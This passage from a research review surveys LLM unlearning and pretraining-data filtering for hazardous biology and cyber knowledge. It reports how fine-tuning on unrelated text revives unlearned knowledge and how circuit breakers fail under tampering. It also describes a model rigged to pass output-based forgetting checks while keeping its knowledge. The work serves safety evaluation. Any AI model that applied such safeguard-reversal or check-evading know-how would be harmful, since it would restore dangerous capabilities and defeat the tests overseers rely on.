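Training on unrelated text almost entirely avoids the problem of related facts. The project that repeated Arditi and Chughtai's direction test on six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct also fine-tuned each version on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. One person carried out this informal 2026 project during a short AI safety programme, so its exact numbers deserve some caution.

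Two of the six models included a safeguard from Wang, Zhang and colleagues' *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (2025). The safeguard adds a penalty during unlearning that is meant to keep the model stable if someone later fine-tunes it on another task. Another model had been trained to reply that it doesn't know. The original model scored 73.2% on WMDP-Bio.

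| Unlearning method | WMDP-Bio before | WMDP-Bio after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1% | 69.5% | 62.5% | 59.2% |
| RMU with the penalty | 34.0% | 57.8% | 65.3% | 59.4% |
| NPO | 26.8% | 49.3% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| NPO with the penalty | 27.2% | 44.3% | 54.7% | 57.1% |
| "I don't know" training | 35.2% | 40.4% | 47.3% | 41.1% |
| Gradient difference | 26.4% | 54.1% | 24.9% | 54.7% |

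Fine-tuning on data without any biology restored 92% of the accuracy the RMU model had lost. The model's MMLU score fell slightly, so a general improvement can't explain the gain. Subtracting the disruptive direction from the same model had restored only 57% of the lost accuracy. Much of what the subtraction failed to restore was therefore still in the weights, and further training could recover it.

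The gradient difference result needs a different interpretation, because unlearning had reduced that model to guessing on MMLU as well as on biology. Both scores rose by almost 30 percentage points after the mathematics training, which may have restored the model's general ability to answer questions, including those on biology. In that case the biology knowledge must have survived unlearning, but the result gives no evidence that unlearning had targeted biology specifically.

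Multiple-choice scores exaggerate how much usable knowledge returned, as they did in the direction test. In that test, sound reasoning supported only 40% to 47% of the recovered answers sampled from the two RMU-type models. The original model's reasoning contradicted its answers only about 7% of the time. A smaller check after the mathematics training showed a similar pattern, though the grader knew which model had written each answer.

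Wang and colleagues had already found that fine-tuning on school mathematics and news classification undoes both RMU and NPO in Zephyr-7B. In their tests, as in the later project, RMU lost its effect faster. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found the opposite. RMU withstood unrelated training better than NPO on multiple-choice questions, though NPO did better when the training text came from the forget set. The three studies used models with different settings, and the strength of the unlearning in each model could easily change which method lasts longer. It isn't clear which method is more robust, but all three studies found that unrelated training weakens both.

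Some of NPO's apparent robustness may also reflect damage to the model. Fan and colleagues asked the models to answer WMDP questions in their own words and measured how often the answers conveyed the correct fact. The original model's answers did so 70% of the time, the RMU model's 16% and the NPO model's 2%, although the two unlearned models had almost the same multiple-choice scores. In one example, the NPO model repeated a meaningless fragment of text. Fine-tuning has to restore such a model's ability to write before its answers can show what knowledge remains.

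### Why unrelated text can work

Fine-tuning a model on arithmetic can revive virology knowledge it had unlearned. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) argues that the form of the training text matters more than its subject. In an earlier benchmark, text on a closely related topic appeared to revive the most knowledge, but models were trained for longer on some datasets than on others. When Yoon and colleagues trained for the same amount on every dataset, most of the difference disappeared. Meaningless Latin filler revived a model's unlearned knowledge of Harry Potter about as well as descriptions of the characters did.

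They then used TOFU to separate the effect of a question's form from that of its subject. The model had to forget ten invented authors, and the test asked for the full name of an author with a given birthplace and date of birth. One set of fine-tuning questions was about the same ten authors but asked for other details, such as their occupations. The other set asked for full names in the same wording as the test, but about different authors. The second set restored the forgotten names much more effectively under all three unlearning methods they tried, even though questions in the first set could contain those names.

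Yoon and colleagues divided each answer into its stock phrasing ("The full name of the author is ...") and the name that followed. As unlearning went on, the loss rose more on the stock phrasing than on the name. The model had mostly learned not to begin that kind of sentence, so the name returned once training on other authors restored the phrasing. When they reworded the forget set in many ways before unlearning with gradient ascent, the model lost phrasing and names about equally, and the names did not return in their tests.

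TOFU's questions are unusually repetitive, so the effect is probably weaker for the biology papers used to unlearn hazardous knowledge. If it does carry over, fine-tuning on school problems could restore the biology knowledge just by training the model to answer questions again. The effect also means that an attempt to recover knowledge may fail only because the researchers chose the wrong kind of text.

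### Testing the tests

Besides relearning, researchers look for hidden knowledge with methods such as linear probes and the logit lens. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read a fact from the model's activations. The logit lens applies the network's final matrix to an earlier layer's activations to show what the model would predict at that layer. These methods can disagree, and for an ordinary unlearned model nobody knows whether the knowledge is still there. Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, therefore built models in which this is known.

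The facts are the birthplaces of 156 invented people, each born in one of 12 cities. Kaleem used two small models, GPT-2 Small with 124 million weights and Qwen3-0.6B-Base with 596 million, and made three kinds of model from each:

- The *present* model learned the birthplaces of 108 people, including 48 whom the other models should not know.
- The *absent* model had the same training without those 48 people. It named their birthplaces 2% to 6% of the time, no better than guessing.
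- The *suppressed* models started as the present model and then unlearned the 48 people with NPO, but only the last layer or roughly the last quarter of the layers could change. The layers below were frozen, so their activations still encoded the birthplaces exactly as before.

A test that can detect removal should give different results for the suppressed and absent models. Kaleem compares two models using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen person scores higher in the first model than in the second. A value of 0.5 means the test can't distinguish the models, and a value near 0 or 1 means it nearly always can. To keep the comparison fair, Kaleem used each unlearned model at the first point where it had forgotten enough without losing too much of its other knowledge or its ability to predict ordinary text.

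The models' answers barely distinguished suppressed models from absent ones, with an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.58 whether Kaleem used the original questions or reworded ones. Someone who only asked the models questions would have concluded that the suppressed ones had forgotten, although their lower layers still encoded every birthplace. Tests of the models' internals did separate the two groups. To test relearning, Kaleem fine-tuned each model on half of the 48 people and compared the gain on the other half with the gain from training on people the model had never learned about.

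Kaleem then ran the same tests on models that had unlearned the facts with ordinary NPO and RMU. The table gives the AUROC against the absent model. All values are for Qwen3 except the relearning range for the suppressed models, which covers both base models.

| Test | Suppressed | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe at the last layer | 0.83–0.88 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.50 |
| Logit lens in the middle layers | 0.88–0.99 | 0.32–0.42 | 0.76 |
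| Gain from relearning | 0.65–0.80 | 0.58–0.61 | 0.82 |

The probe picked the right city for 10% of the forgotten people in both the RMU model and the absent model, which never learned the birthplaces, so the two are indistinguishable on this test. In the relearning test, however, the RMU model resembles the suppressed models, which certainly still contain the birthplaces.

The result for NPO is less clear. Kaleem describes it as relearning much faster than a never-taught model, based on a scale that puts the absent model at 0 and the present model at 1. The NPO models score 0.70 to 0.84 and RMU scores 3.2. But the present model already knows all the birthplaces and has little room to gain, so it is a poor reference point, and Kaleem warns that the scale is unstable. On the AUROC, NPO's relearning result is no further from 0.5 than its probe result at the last layer. At three quarters of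 the depth, the probe gives 0.54, which is closer to the absent model. The two NPO models based on GPT-2 show a somewhat larger relearning effect, at 0.61 and 0.69. The relearning test also included only one absent model, so it's hard to say how much of a small difference is noise.

The logit lens showed that, in the middle layers, the NPO models gave the correct city a lower probability than the absent model did, so NPO had suppressed the answer well before the output. This is evidence against the idea that output-based unlearning always acts only on the last few layers, at least in a model this small.

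### Why a low probe score does not prove removal

Even if a fact is missing from the activations that a probe reads, relearning can still easily restore it from the weights.

Suppose one value vector in an MLP adds "Vienna" to the residual stream whenever its coefficient is high. Unlearning could leave the vector alone and push the coefficient to zero. Even a good probe on the residual stream would then find no trace of Vienna, but a small weight change that raised the coefficient again would bring the answer back. Hong and colleagues found that in larger models, the value vectors survived unlearning but the model stopped retrieving them. Kaleem similarly proposes that fast relearning may depend on weights that are still close to those of the present model, even when the activations no longer carry a linear signal.

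Kaleem's experiment has clear limits. The models are tiny by current standards, and each fact is a single token learned by fine-tuning. RMU never reached the required balance of forgetting and damage on GPT-2 and only just reached it on Qwen3, while NPO on Qwen3 needed a looser limit on damage. Gradient difference failed on both models. But other work supports the result for RMU. Li and colleagues' probes did little better than chance on a model with seven billion weights, and Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned the same model and recovered most of its score on biology knowledge, which it had learned in pretraining.

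### When a model forgets too much

Kaleem also found a clue in the output probabilities. Every unlearned model, including the suppressed ones, gave a person's true birthplace a much lower probability than the absent model did, with an AUROC of 0.10 to 0.17. A lack of knowledge about the person would not make the correct city less probable than other cities. For RMU on Qwen3, the correct city was typically about 2,400 times less probable than in the absent model. NPO lowered the probability much further, but part of that drop was general damage, since it also occurred for people the model had never learned about.

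Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, saw the same overshoot in a larger set of experiments with invented facts and five model families. Gradient ascent and NPO raised the loss on forgotten facts far beyond that of a model retrained without them. But on rephrasings not used in the unlearning, 77% to 87% of the models from methods that train on a loss still showed signs of the knowledge. Their figure of 2.82 nats (a unit of loss) refers to undershoot. Models that seemed adequate on the familiar wordings had a lower loss on new ones than a model never taught the facts would, so they had retained the facts. Kaleem mistakenly cites this figure as another case of overshoot.

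An unusually low probability is a useful warning sign because checking for it requires no access to the weights, only a comparable model that never learned the facts. But someone could deliberately evade this check. Yang and Yeung took models with all their knowledge intact and subtracted a fixed amount from the scores of the answers that were supposed to be forgotten. In 12 of 45 cases, the altered model passed all of their output-based tests. They note that detecting this would require access to the model's internals or a relearning test, since such a model relearns the answers immediately.

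Measuring how far the activations have moved doesn't reliably show whether information has been erased either. An earlier, unpublished version of Kaleem's study counted a change as specific to the forgotten facts if activations for the people in those facts had moved at least 1.5 times as far as activations for people the model had never learned about. Kaleem tried this rule on LEACE, a procedure that erases all the information a linear probe could read about a concept. On GPT-2 the ratio was between 1.08 and 1.40 at every layer, so LEACE failed the test even though it had erased the information. On Qwen3, a model in which the facts were only suppressed passed with a ratio of 1.60 at the last layer, although the 27 layers below had not changed at all.

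## How filtering pretraining data works and how well it holds

Unlearned models relearn quickly because much of the knowledge is still in their weights. A model that was never trained on the subject should have no such knowledge to recover, so anyone who wants the ability would have to teach it from the beginning. In practice, the protection depends on how much of the subject gets past the filter and how fast a model can learn the rest later.

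### Screening half a billion documents

O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on 500 billion tokens of web text in the main stage, then on 50 billion tokens in a shorter annealing stage that included many more scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and examples of instructions with answers. They made the annealing data unusually rich in science so that the unfiltered model would learn enough biology for filtering to make a visible difference. The two stages together drew on about 500 million documents, too many for people to read.

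Their filter therefore starts with a simple text search. To build the list of terms, they had a language model extract technical vocabulary from 15,231 of the papers in Li and colleagues' WMDP-Bio forget set. They then dropped terms that were unrelated to biological risk or that occurred mostly in ordinary biology papers, which left 6,178. The search sets aside any document that contains at least two of these terms. More than 90% of documents contain fewer and go straight into the training data.

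On labelled test documents, the search found 98% of the hazardous ones, but only 44% to 58% of the documents it set aside were hazardous. A second stage can restore some of the harmless ones. It uses ModernBERT, a small language model that O'Brien and colleagues trained as a classifier on about 198,000 labelled documents. Nearly all the hazardous examples were scientific papers, so the researchers also had a language model rewrite these as lectures, exams and articles to help the classifier recognise the same content in other forms. The classifier splits long documents into pieces and rejects a document if it estimates that any piece has more than a 1.05% probability of being hazardous. When this threshold was raised to 50%, the share of annealing documents removed fell from about 5% to 2%.

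The two main versions of the filter differ only in the annealing stage. The strong filter skips the classifier and deletes every document with two listed terms, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage and 9.36% in the annealing stage. The weak filter uses the classifier during annealing and removed 4.96% of the documents in that stage. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so the filtered ones saw some text more than once. Building and running the most compute-intensive version of the pipeline added only 0.83% to the computation needed to train a model.

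### What the filtered models know

O'Brien and colleagues also trained models with the other two combinations of filters. The table gives the scores on the 868 WMDP-Bio questions that are harder to guess, and on the version of the test in which the model rates each answer separately. Random guessing would score 25% on both. The last column averages MMLU with three tests of common sense and reading comprehension.

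| Main stage | Annealing stage | WMDP-Bio, multiple choice | WMDP-Bio, rated separately | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | No filter | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Search only | Search only (strong filter) | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Search only | Search and classifier (weak filter) | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Search and classifier | Search and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |
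| Search and classifier | Search only | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% | 56.2% |

Filtering brought the models down to about chance when they rated each answer separately, but they stayed roughly ten points above chance on the multiple-choice questions. They may have learned some of the biology from documents the filter missed, or used clues in the answer options. Unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain the low scores, because further training on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents raised the scores of the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one by only about two points each.

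The differences between the filters are too small to tell which works best, because a score on 868 questions has a standard error of about 1.6 points. All four combinations filter both stages, so the results don't show how much protection would remain if a developer filtered only one.

For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breakers to the unfiltered model, with and without latent adversarial training, in which the model trains while an adversary alters its activations to bring the unwanted behaviour back. Before any tampering, these safeguards did about as well as filtering. They lowered the multiple-choice score slightly more, but filtering did slightly better when the model rated each answer separately.

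### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

The difference appeared when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned each model for two passes over the WMDP-Bio forget set, a total of 305 million tokens in about 10,000 steps. They ran this attack four times, updating all the weights in two runs and training only small adapters in the other two. The filtered models resisted the attack longest on both versions of the test, by more than a factor of ten according to the paper. They left TAR, a method designed to resist fine-tuning, out of the comparison because it takes a lot of computation and earlier studies had found that it failed under attack and damaged general abilities.

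They then fine-tuned the models in the same way on Wikipedia articles instead of biology papers. The circuit breakers quickly stopped working, with or without the adversarial training, while the filtered models' biology scores did not change. This is the best evidence in the study that the two approaches leave a model in different states. The models with circuit breakers must still have had the knowledge in their weights, like the RMU model that recovered after training on school mathematics.

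Suppose an attacker wants a model to answer questions about a hundred facts but has text on only twenty of them. If the facts are still in the weights, training on the twenty can bring back most of the others, as Deeb and Roger found. If the model never learned the facts, it will learn the twenty and perhaps a little that follows from them. The attacker then needs text on all hundred, and the work required grows with the amount of knowledge to be supplied.

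The biology attack supplied that knowledge, since the forget set includes papers that specialists used to write the WMDP-Bio questions. The attack therefore measured how quickly a filtered model learns the subject from text it sees only twice. An attacker might teach the model faster by rewriting the same facts in many forms. O'Brien and colleagues think other attacks would probably work better than theirs.

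They also concede that 10,000 steps is not many. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect the data to be the harder part. Li and colleagues spent more than $200,000 on the WMDP datasets and questions, and truly dangerous text would be harder to obtain. Nobody knows how good such a dataset would have to be. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) raises a more basic objection. It re-tested the unfiltered and strongly filtered models after rescaling their weights without changing their behaviour, and argues that missing information does not guarantee resistance.

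### When the prompt supplies the knowledge

A filtered model lacks certain facts but can still understand text about them. To test how much this matters, O'Brien and colleagues had another model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of papers in the forget set. Experts should be able to answer the questions from memory, and anyone should be able to answer them with the abstract in front of them. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract, as it would if a model could search the web.

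Circuit breakers stopped filtered models from using hazardous facts supplied in the prompt, because they disrupt the processing of hazardous text wherever the facts come from. Adding them to a filtered model also made it more resistant to prompts with worked examples and to attacks on its activations, and perhaps slightly more resistant to fine-tuning. The two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood fine-tuning followed by questions with the abstract in the prompt. Fine-tuning can disable the circuit breakers, so they protect an open-weight model only until someone fine-tunes it. The abstract then supplies the facts that filtering removed.

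This weakness may matter less than it seems, since a person who can find the right document for the model can also read it. It could even be useful in a closed model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could offer the same filtered model to everyone but give only trusted users access to a database of sensitive research.

They also tried teaching the model falsehoods, rather than only withholding information. They had a language model rewrite the forget set with incorrect biology and mixed the result into the annealing data. The filtered models then learned the real biology slightly more slowly, as measured by multiple-choice questions. On other tests, the false documents often raised the models' scores, possibly because text that sounded like biology helped them guess.

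Filtering seems to work much less well for a model's general tendencies than for its knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested two small models from another research group, one trained on unfiltered data and the other on data without toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly harder to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests, and it was much easier to mislead with examples in the prompt. O'Brien's team suspects that a model needs specific documents to learn how a virus spreads, but can learn a willingness to help with anything from almost any text.

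### Filtering single tokens

Deleting whole documents is a crude way to remove a subject. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, were too small to show dangerous abilities, so Rathi and Radford tried to remove medicine while preserving biology. Only about 23% of the documents in their web data contained no medical tokens. Their document classifier marked 18% of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in these were medical. Deleting these documents would have discarded the non-medical half too, and still missed short medical passages elsewhere.

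Rathi and Radford labelled the tokens with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations down into features with recognisable meanings. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that it covered a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter" and not only its last word. Labelling all the data this way would have taken too much compute, so they trained a much smaller classifier on a sample of the labels. It processes text in both directions, because the words that distinguish a biological virus from a computer virus may come before or after "virus".

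They tried two ways of using the labels. In loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens but gets no training signal for predicting them. Write xₜ for the token at position t, and let mₜ be 1 if that token is medical and 0 otherwise. The loss for a text is then

loss = −Σ (1 − mₜ) log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

The model could still learn something about medical words from how they affect the ordinary words that follow. Token removal prevents this by also replacing each medical token with a placeholder, but the placeholders leave gaps in the text.

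Models with 521 million weights kept more of their biology knowledge under token filtering than under document filtering for the same loss of medical ability. Filtered models with 1.8 billion weights scored about as well as guessing on two medical exams, and token filtering reduced the correctness of their free-form answers at least tenfold. One model trained with loss masking attributed botulism, a form of food poisoning, to bullying, peer pressure and social media.

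Rathi and Radford also measured how much filtering slows down learning. They took the compute used to train a filtered model, C₁, and estimated the compute C₂ with which an unfiltered model would predict medical text equally well:

slowdown = C₁ / C₂.

For their largest models, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token removal, and it increased with model size. The 7,000 figure deserves some caution. If training compute grows with the square of model size, as is usual in such experiments, their largest model used roughly 900 times as much compute as their smallest. A factor of 7,000 would then depend on extending the trend to models smaller than any in the series.

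### How much longer an attack takes

Resistance to fine-tuning has to be measured separately, because a 7,000-fold slowdown in pretraining does not mean that an attacker needs 7,000 times as much computing power. Rathi and Radford trained each model on medical papers until it predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered model. At 1.8 billion weights, the model trained with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens as the RMU model. The loss-masking model needed 3 times as many, and the document-filtering model only 1.5 times as many.

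The factor of 1.5 is far below the advantage that O'Brien and colleagues found for document filtering. Part of the gap may arise because the attack in this case had to restore medical ability completely. The RMU model started with a much higher loss than the filtered models, but most of that excess disappeared within a few steps, while the filtered models improved gradually. An attacker who needed only partial recovery would therefore probably find the RMU model much easier to attack than the factor suggests. The studies also used different subjects, model sizes and unlearning methods.

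RMU might have been more robust with a better retain set. Rathi and Radford used old books from Project Gutenberg, which are as easy to tell from medical papers as Wikipedia text was from biology papers in the original RMU experiments. However, the choice of retain set is unlikely to explain all of the thirteenfold difference. RMU also weakened faster than filtering as the models grew.

Suppressing a subject during pretraining may resist fine-tuning better than filtering does. In *DETER* (2026), teaching the subject to a model trained this way took about 1.8 to 3 times as much fine-tuning as teaching it to a model trained on filtered data.

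Rathi and Radford found that models pretrained with token removal can recognise the questions they should refuse, even though they know little about the subject. After training to refuse medical questions and answer others, these models refused about twice as many medical questions as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in other refusals. Models pretrained with document filtering did badly, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suspect that the token-filtered models learn to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. This would also explain why these models were worse at telling two branches of medicine apart, which limits how finely a developer can control them.

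### What filtering costs

The most obvious drawback of filtering is that it removes some harmless documents by mistake. O'Brien and colleagues found that even the weak filter removed an article about a college basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID-19 and a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering. Such mistakes waste data but don't make the model more dangerous.

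Missing even a few documents can make filtering less effective. When Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped some of their labels, a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. Their best classifier already disagreed with the original labels on 11% of tokens. A developer can compensate by deleting anything even slightly suspicious, but this reduced performance on every subject. Selective gradient masking, which is meant to confine a subject to one part of the network during pretraining, might be less affected by such errors.

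O'Brien and colleagues built their filter from the forget set that accompanies their main test, which gave them an advantage. For a subject without such a collection of papers, a developer would have to decide what counts as hazardous and find examples. Even a perfect classifier of subject matter might miss text that contributes to a dangerous ability without mentioning the subject. Larger models may also need fewer examples to learn from, so the few that the filter misses could matter more. Filtering grew more effective as models got larger in Rathi and Radford's experiments, but they warn that the trend could reverse in models much larger than theirs.

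The loss of related knowledge is harder to assess. In Rathi and Radford's tests, token filtering slightly lowered scores on biology questions and had no visible effect on less related subjects. O'Brien and colleagues saw no overall damage outside biology. They tested harmless biology with high-school and college questions but excluded virology and medical genetics, which overlap too much with WMDP-Bio. A doctor might notice losses that these tests miss. The weak filter removed a review of possible causes of Crohn's disease and a study of patients with hepatitis B, both of which would be useful to a medical assistant.

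Finally, a developer who wants to remove another subject has to pretrain again. O'Brien and colleagues needed about five days on 128 graphics processors to pretrain each model, and the contract for all their pretraining runs came to $476,000. A leading model would cost far more. Filtering only the later part of training loses most of the benefit. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, starting the filter 40% of the way through made it about ten times less effective.

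Putting knowledge back into a model is easier than removing it. Rathi and Radford suggest that a developer could release a filtered model to the public, then train a copy on the missing text for trusted users. They expect this training to be reasonably cheap for the developer but still expensive for an attacker. The difference depends partly on who has the text, so a well-funded attacker with a good collection of papers could train a similar copy.

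### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Leaving out only some of the training material may gain a developer little. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with nearly three trillion weights. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training to limit misuse. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81%. The released model therefore failed twice as many tasks, but it was still far more capable than its predecessor, Kimi K3, which had solved 33.3%.

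This was probably not a test of filtering from the start of pretraining. In its announcement on the Kimi website, Moonshot describes K3.1 Pro as a version of K3 with much more training added after pretraining. If the company removed the material only from the added training, the model would have kept whatever K3 had learned about hacking.

Hacking ability may also be harder to filter out than knowledge of biology, because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as writing and repairing one, and Moonshot wanted K3.1 Pro to be better at programming. A filter can remove descriptions of known attacks, but a model that understands code well enough may work out new ones. The points Moonshot gave up may also have done little to limit misuse, since Constantin notes that a rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7% on the same test.

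## Measuring a weight change by size, location and rank

Post-hoc unlearning may be easy to reverse because it barely changes the weights, or changes them in only a few places or directions. Researchers can check this by comparing the weights before and after. If an intervention turns a weight matrix W into W′, the weight change is

ΔW = W′ − W.

A model with seven billion weights has seven billion of these differences, so they need summarising.

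### Three measurements

The usual measure of a matrix's size is its Frobenius norm, ‖W‖_F, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Dividing the size of the change by the size of the original matrix gives the relative norm:

relative norm = ‖ΔW‖_F / ‖W‖_F.

A value of 0.01 means the change is 1% as large as the weights. Dividing by the size of the weights is necessary because matrices differ in scale, so a change that is large for one may be negligible for another.

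The layer profile gives the location of the change. Write ΔW_l for the change to all the weights in layer l of a network with L layers. The layer's share is

share of layer l = ‖ΔW_l‖_F² / (‖ΔW₁‖_F² + … + ‖ΔW_L‖_F²).

The formula uses squared norms because they add up across matrices, so the shares sum to 1. *Statistical Roughness-Informed Machine Unlearning* (2026) recommends reporting a relative size and a share of the total update for every layer.

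Rank concerns the number of directions in which a matrix changed. Any matrix is a sum of simple pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece detects one direction v in the input and writes one direction u to the output, with a strength σ called a singular value. The rank is the number of pieces with a strength above zero. After ordinary training almost every piece has at least a tiny strength, so the plain rank is close to its maximum and tells us little. The stable rank gives weak pieces less weight:

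stable rank = ‖ΔW‖_F² / ‖ΔW‖₂² = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²,

where ‖ΔW‖₂ is the largest singular value, σ₁. A matrix with singular values 10, 1, 1 and 1 has rank 4 but a stable rank of only 1.03, because a single direction does nearly all the work.

### A patch and a spread-out change

In a simple example, a network has two layers, and each layer's weight matrix is the 4×4 identity, so the input passes through unchanged. Each matrix has a Frobenius norm of 2. One developer adds a patch, 0.4uvᵀ, to layer 2 only, where u and v are unit vectors. Another adds 0.2Q to both layers, where Q is an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length.

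| | Patch | Spread-out change |
|---|---|---|
| Relative norm, layer 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Relative norm, layer 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Layer profile | 0% and 100% | 50% and 50% |
| Stable rank of each changed matrix | 1 | 4 |

The size of the change in layer 2 doesn't distinguish the patch from the spread-out change, since 0.4uvᵀ and 0.2Q both have a Frobenius norm of 0.4. But the patch moves an input of length 1 that points along v by 0.4 and leaves every input at right angles to v unchanged, while the spread-out change moves every input of length 1 by 0.2 in each layer.

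If v is a direction that appears only in hazardous text, the patch barely affects the retain loss, and further training can reverse it by learning a single change that cancels it. The weight change in a patched model should therefore have a small relative norm, a layer profile with one or two tall peaks, and a stable rank close to 1.

The reverse inference is less safe, because a change with all these features can still destroy information. Suppose a layer's weights are the 4,096×4,096 identity matrix and a developer subtracts uuᵀ, where u is a unit vector. The relative norm of the change is 1/64, or about 1.6%, and its stable rank is 1, but the layer's output no longer depends on the input's component along u. If a fact were stored only in that direction, the change would remove it. In a real language model, the residual stream would carry a copy of the input past the layer, so a change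 like this usually isn't enough to erase a fact.

A large change can also leave all the information in place. If the sign of every weight in both layers of the small example is reversed, each layer's change has a relative norm of 2, the change is evenly split, and the stable rank is 4. But the two reversals cancel, so the network's output stays the same. These measurements can show whether a patch is plausible, but only a relearning test can show what knowledge is left.

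### Why unlearning updates tend to have low rank

A weight matrix multiplies an input activation a to produce an output. During training, the computer works out an output gradient g for each token, which gives the direction in which changing that output would raise the loss fastest. The gradient for the whole matrix is a sum with one term per token:

∇L = g₁a₁ᵀ + g₂a₂ᵀ + … + g_Ta_Tᵀ.

Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) use this decomposition in *RepSelect* to analyse changes to MLP matrices. Each term has rank 1, so a batch of T tokens produces a gradient of rank at most T. A batch can contain thousands of tokens, so this limit alone doesn't make the rank low. But most tokens have output gradients close to zero, as Sondej and Yang (2025) point out in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*. A few tokens therefore contribute most of the sum,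 and a matrix of much lower rank can approximate it well.

The gradients that add up to a weight change also resemble one another. Sondej and Yang found that the gradient for unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" had a cosine similarity of 0.84 with the gradient for the same sentence about Spain and Madrid. In the later study, the gradients for German and Spanish translations of the Paris sentence had a cosine similarity of about 0.5 with the original, and those for sentences such as "water contains hydrogen" still had 0.07 to 0.10. Much of each gradient therefore reflects what the sentences have in common rather than the particular fact. As training goes on, these shared parts add up in the same few directions.

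The most common optimisers rescale the update to each weight separately, which can turn a low-rank gradient into a higher-rank update. So it is worth checking the rank of the finished weight change as well as the rank of the gradients.

Sondej and colleagues measured how concentrated the weight change was in models that had unlearned WMDP-Bio. They found the 400 directions in which a layer's input activations vary most on forget-set text. They then took the part of the weight change that lies in those directions and calculated the share of its squared norm in the top 50. An even spread would be 12.5%. In four layers of Llama-3.2-3B, the share was 28% to 41% for NPO and 27% to 37% for gradient difference. In Qwen3-8B, it rose with depth, from 28% in the first layer to 76% in the last for NPO, and from 28% to 84% for gradient difference.

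These percentages show that the updates favour a small set of fairly general directions, associated with common English words and broad themes such as viruses and outbreaks. Ordinary fine-tuning on biology text favoured them too, with 17% to 27% of its change in the top 50 for Llama-3.2-3B, so a concentrated update is not unique to unlearning. The percentages are not stable ranks, because they ignore any change outside the 400 directions and use directions taken from the activations instead of from ΔW.

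The rank a change needs also depends on how much the model has to forget. *Behemoth* (2026) trained a small six-layer model on invented facts, each linking a subject to an object through one of six relations, then edited it using adapters with different maximum ranks. A rank of 32 was enough to change one fact, or to change ten facts in the same way. Changing ten facts in ten different ways took a rank of at least 64. To make the model forget a whole relation, the researchers trained it to give the same answer for every subject. This worked best with a maximum rank of 128 or no limit (256 for this model), and it reduced accuracy on the other relations to 70–80%.

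Training changed the network enough to damage unrelated facts, which counts against the idea that suppression is always a small change. In principle, the model could have kept its knowledge and just learned to give one fixed answer to every question about that relation.

More extensive changes did not guarantee removal either. In another version of the data, two relations always had matching values, so knowing one was enough to infer the other. The researchers trained the model to forget the first and then asked about the second. The higher the rank of the update, the more of the second relation survived. Almost all of it survived unrestricted fine-tuning, which could change the weights in any direction but only suppressed answers about the first relation and left the equivalent information intact.

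### Where the changes are

The few published layer-by-layer measurements mostly show larger weight changes in the later layers. *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* found this pattern in attention matrices, and a study of toxic language found it in whole layers. Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, introduce REPO, which attaches a small classifier to the last layer and trains the language model until the classifier can't distinguish toxic continuations of a prompt from harmless ones. They compared REPO with NPO and DPO by measuring the average relative distance between the old and new weights in each layer.

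All three methods tended to change later layers more than earlier ones. REPO's changes were much larger than the others', especially from the middle of the network to the end. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues attribute this to their loss, which acts directly on the activations of the last layer. But they also trained REPO with a higher learning rate, which makes each training step larger. The rate was twice NPO's on the smallest of their three models, five times on the next and ten times on the largest, so some of the difference in size may come from the learning rate and not the loss. A larger change may also not in itself make unlearning harder to reverse.

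The researchers examined the 2,000 neurons most closely aligned with toxicity, comparing the vector for the pattern each one detects and the value vector it writes before and after training. Under every method, the cosine between the old and new vectors stayed very close to 1, so even REPO barely changed their direction. The neurons' activations on toxic text still shifted noticeably, and REPO shifted them most.

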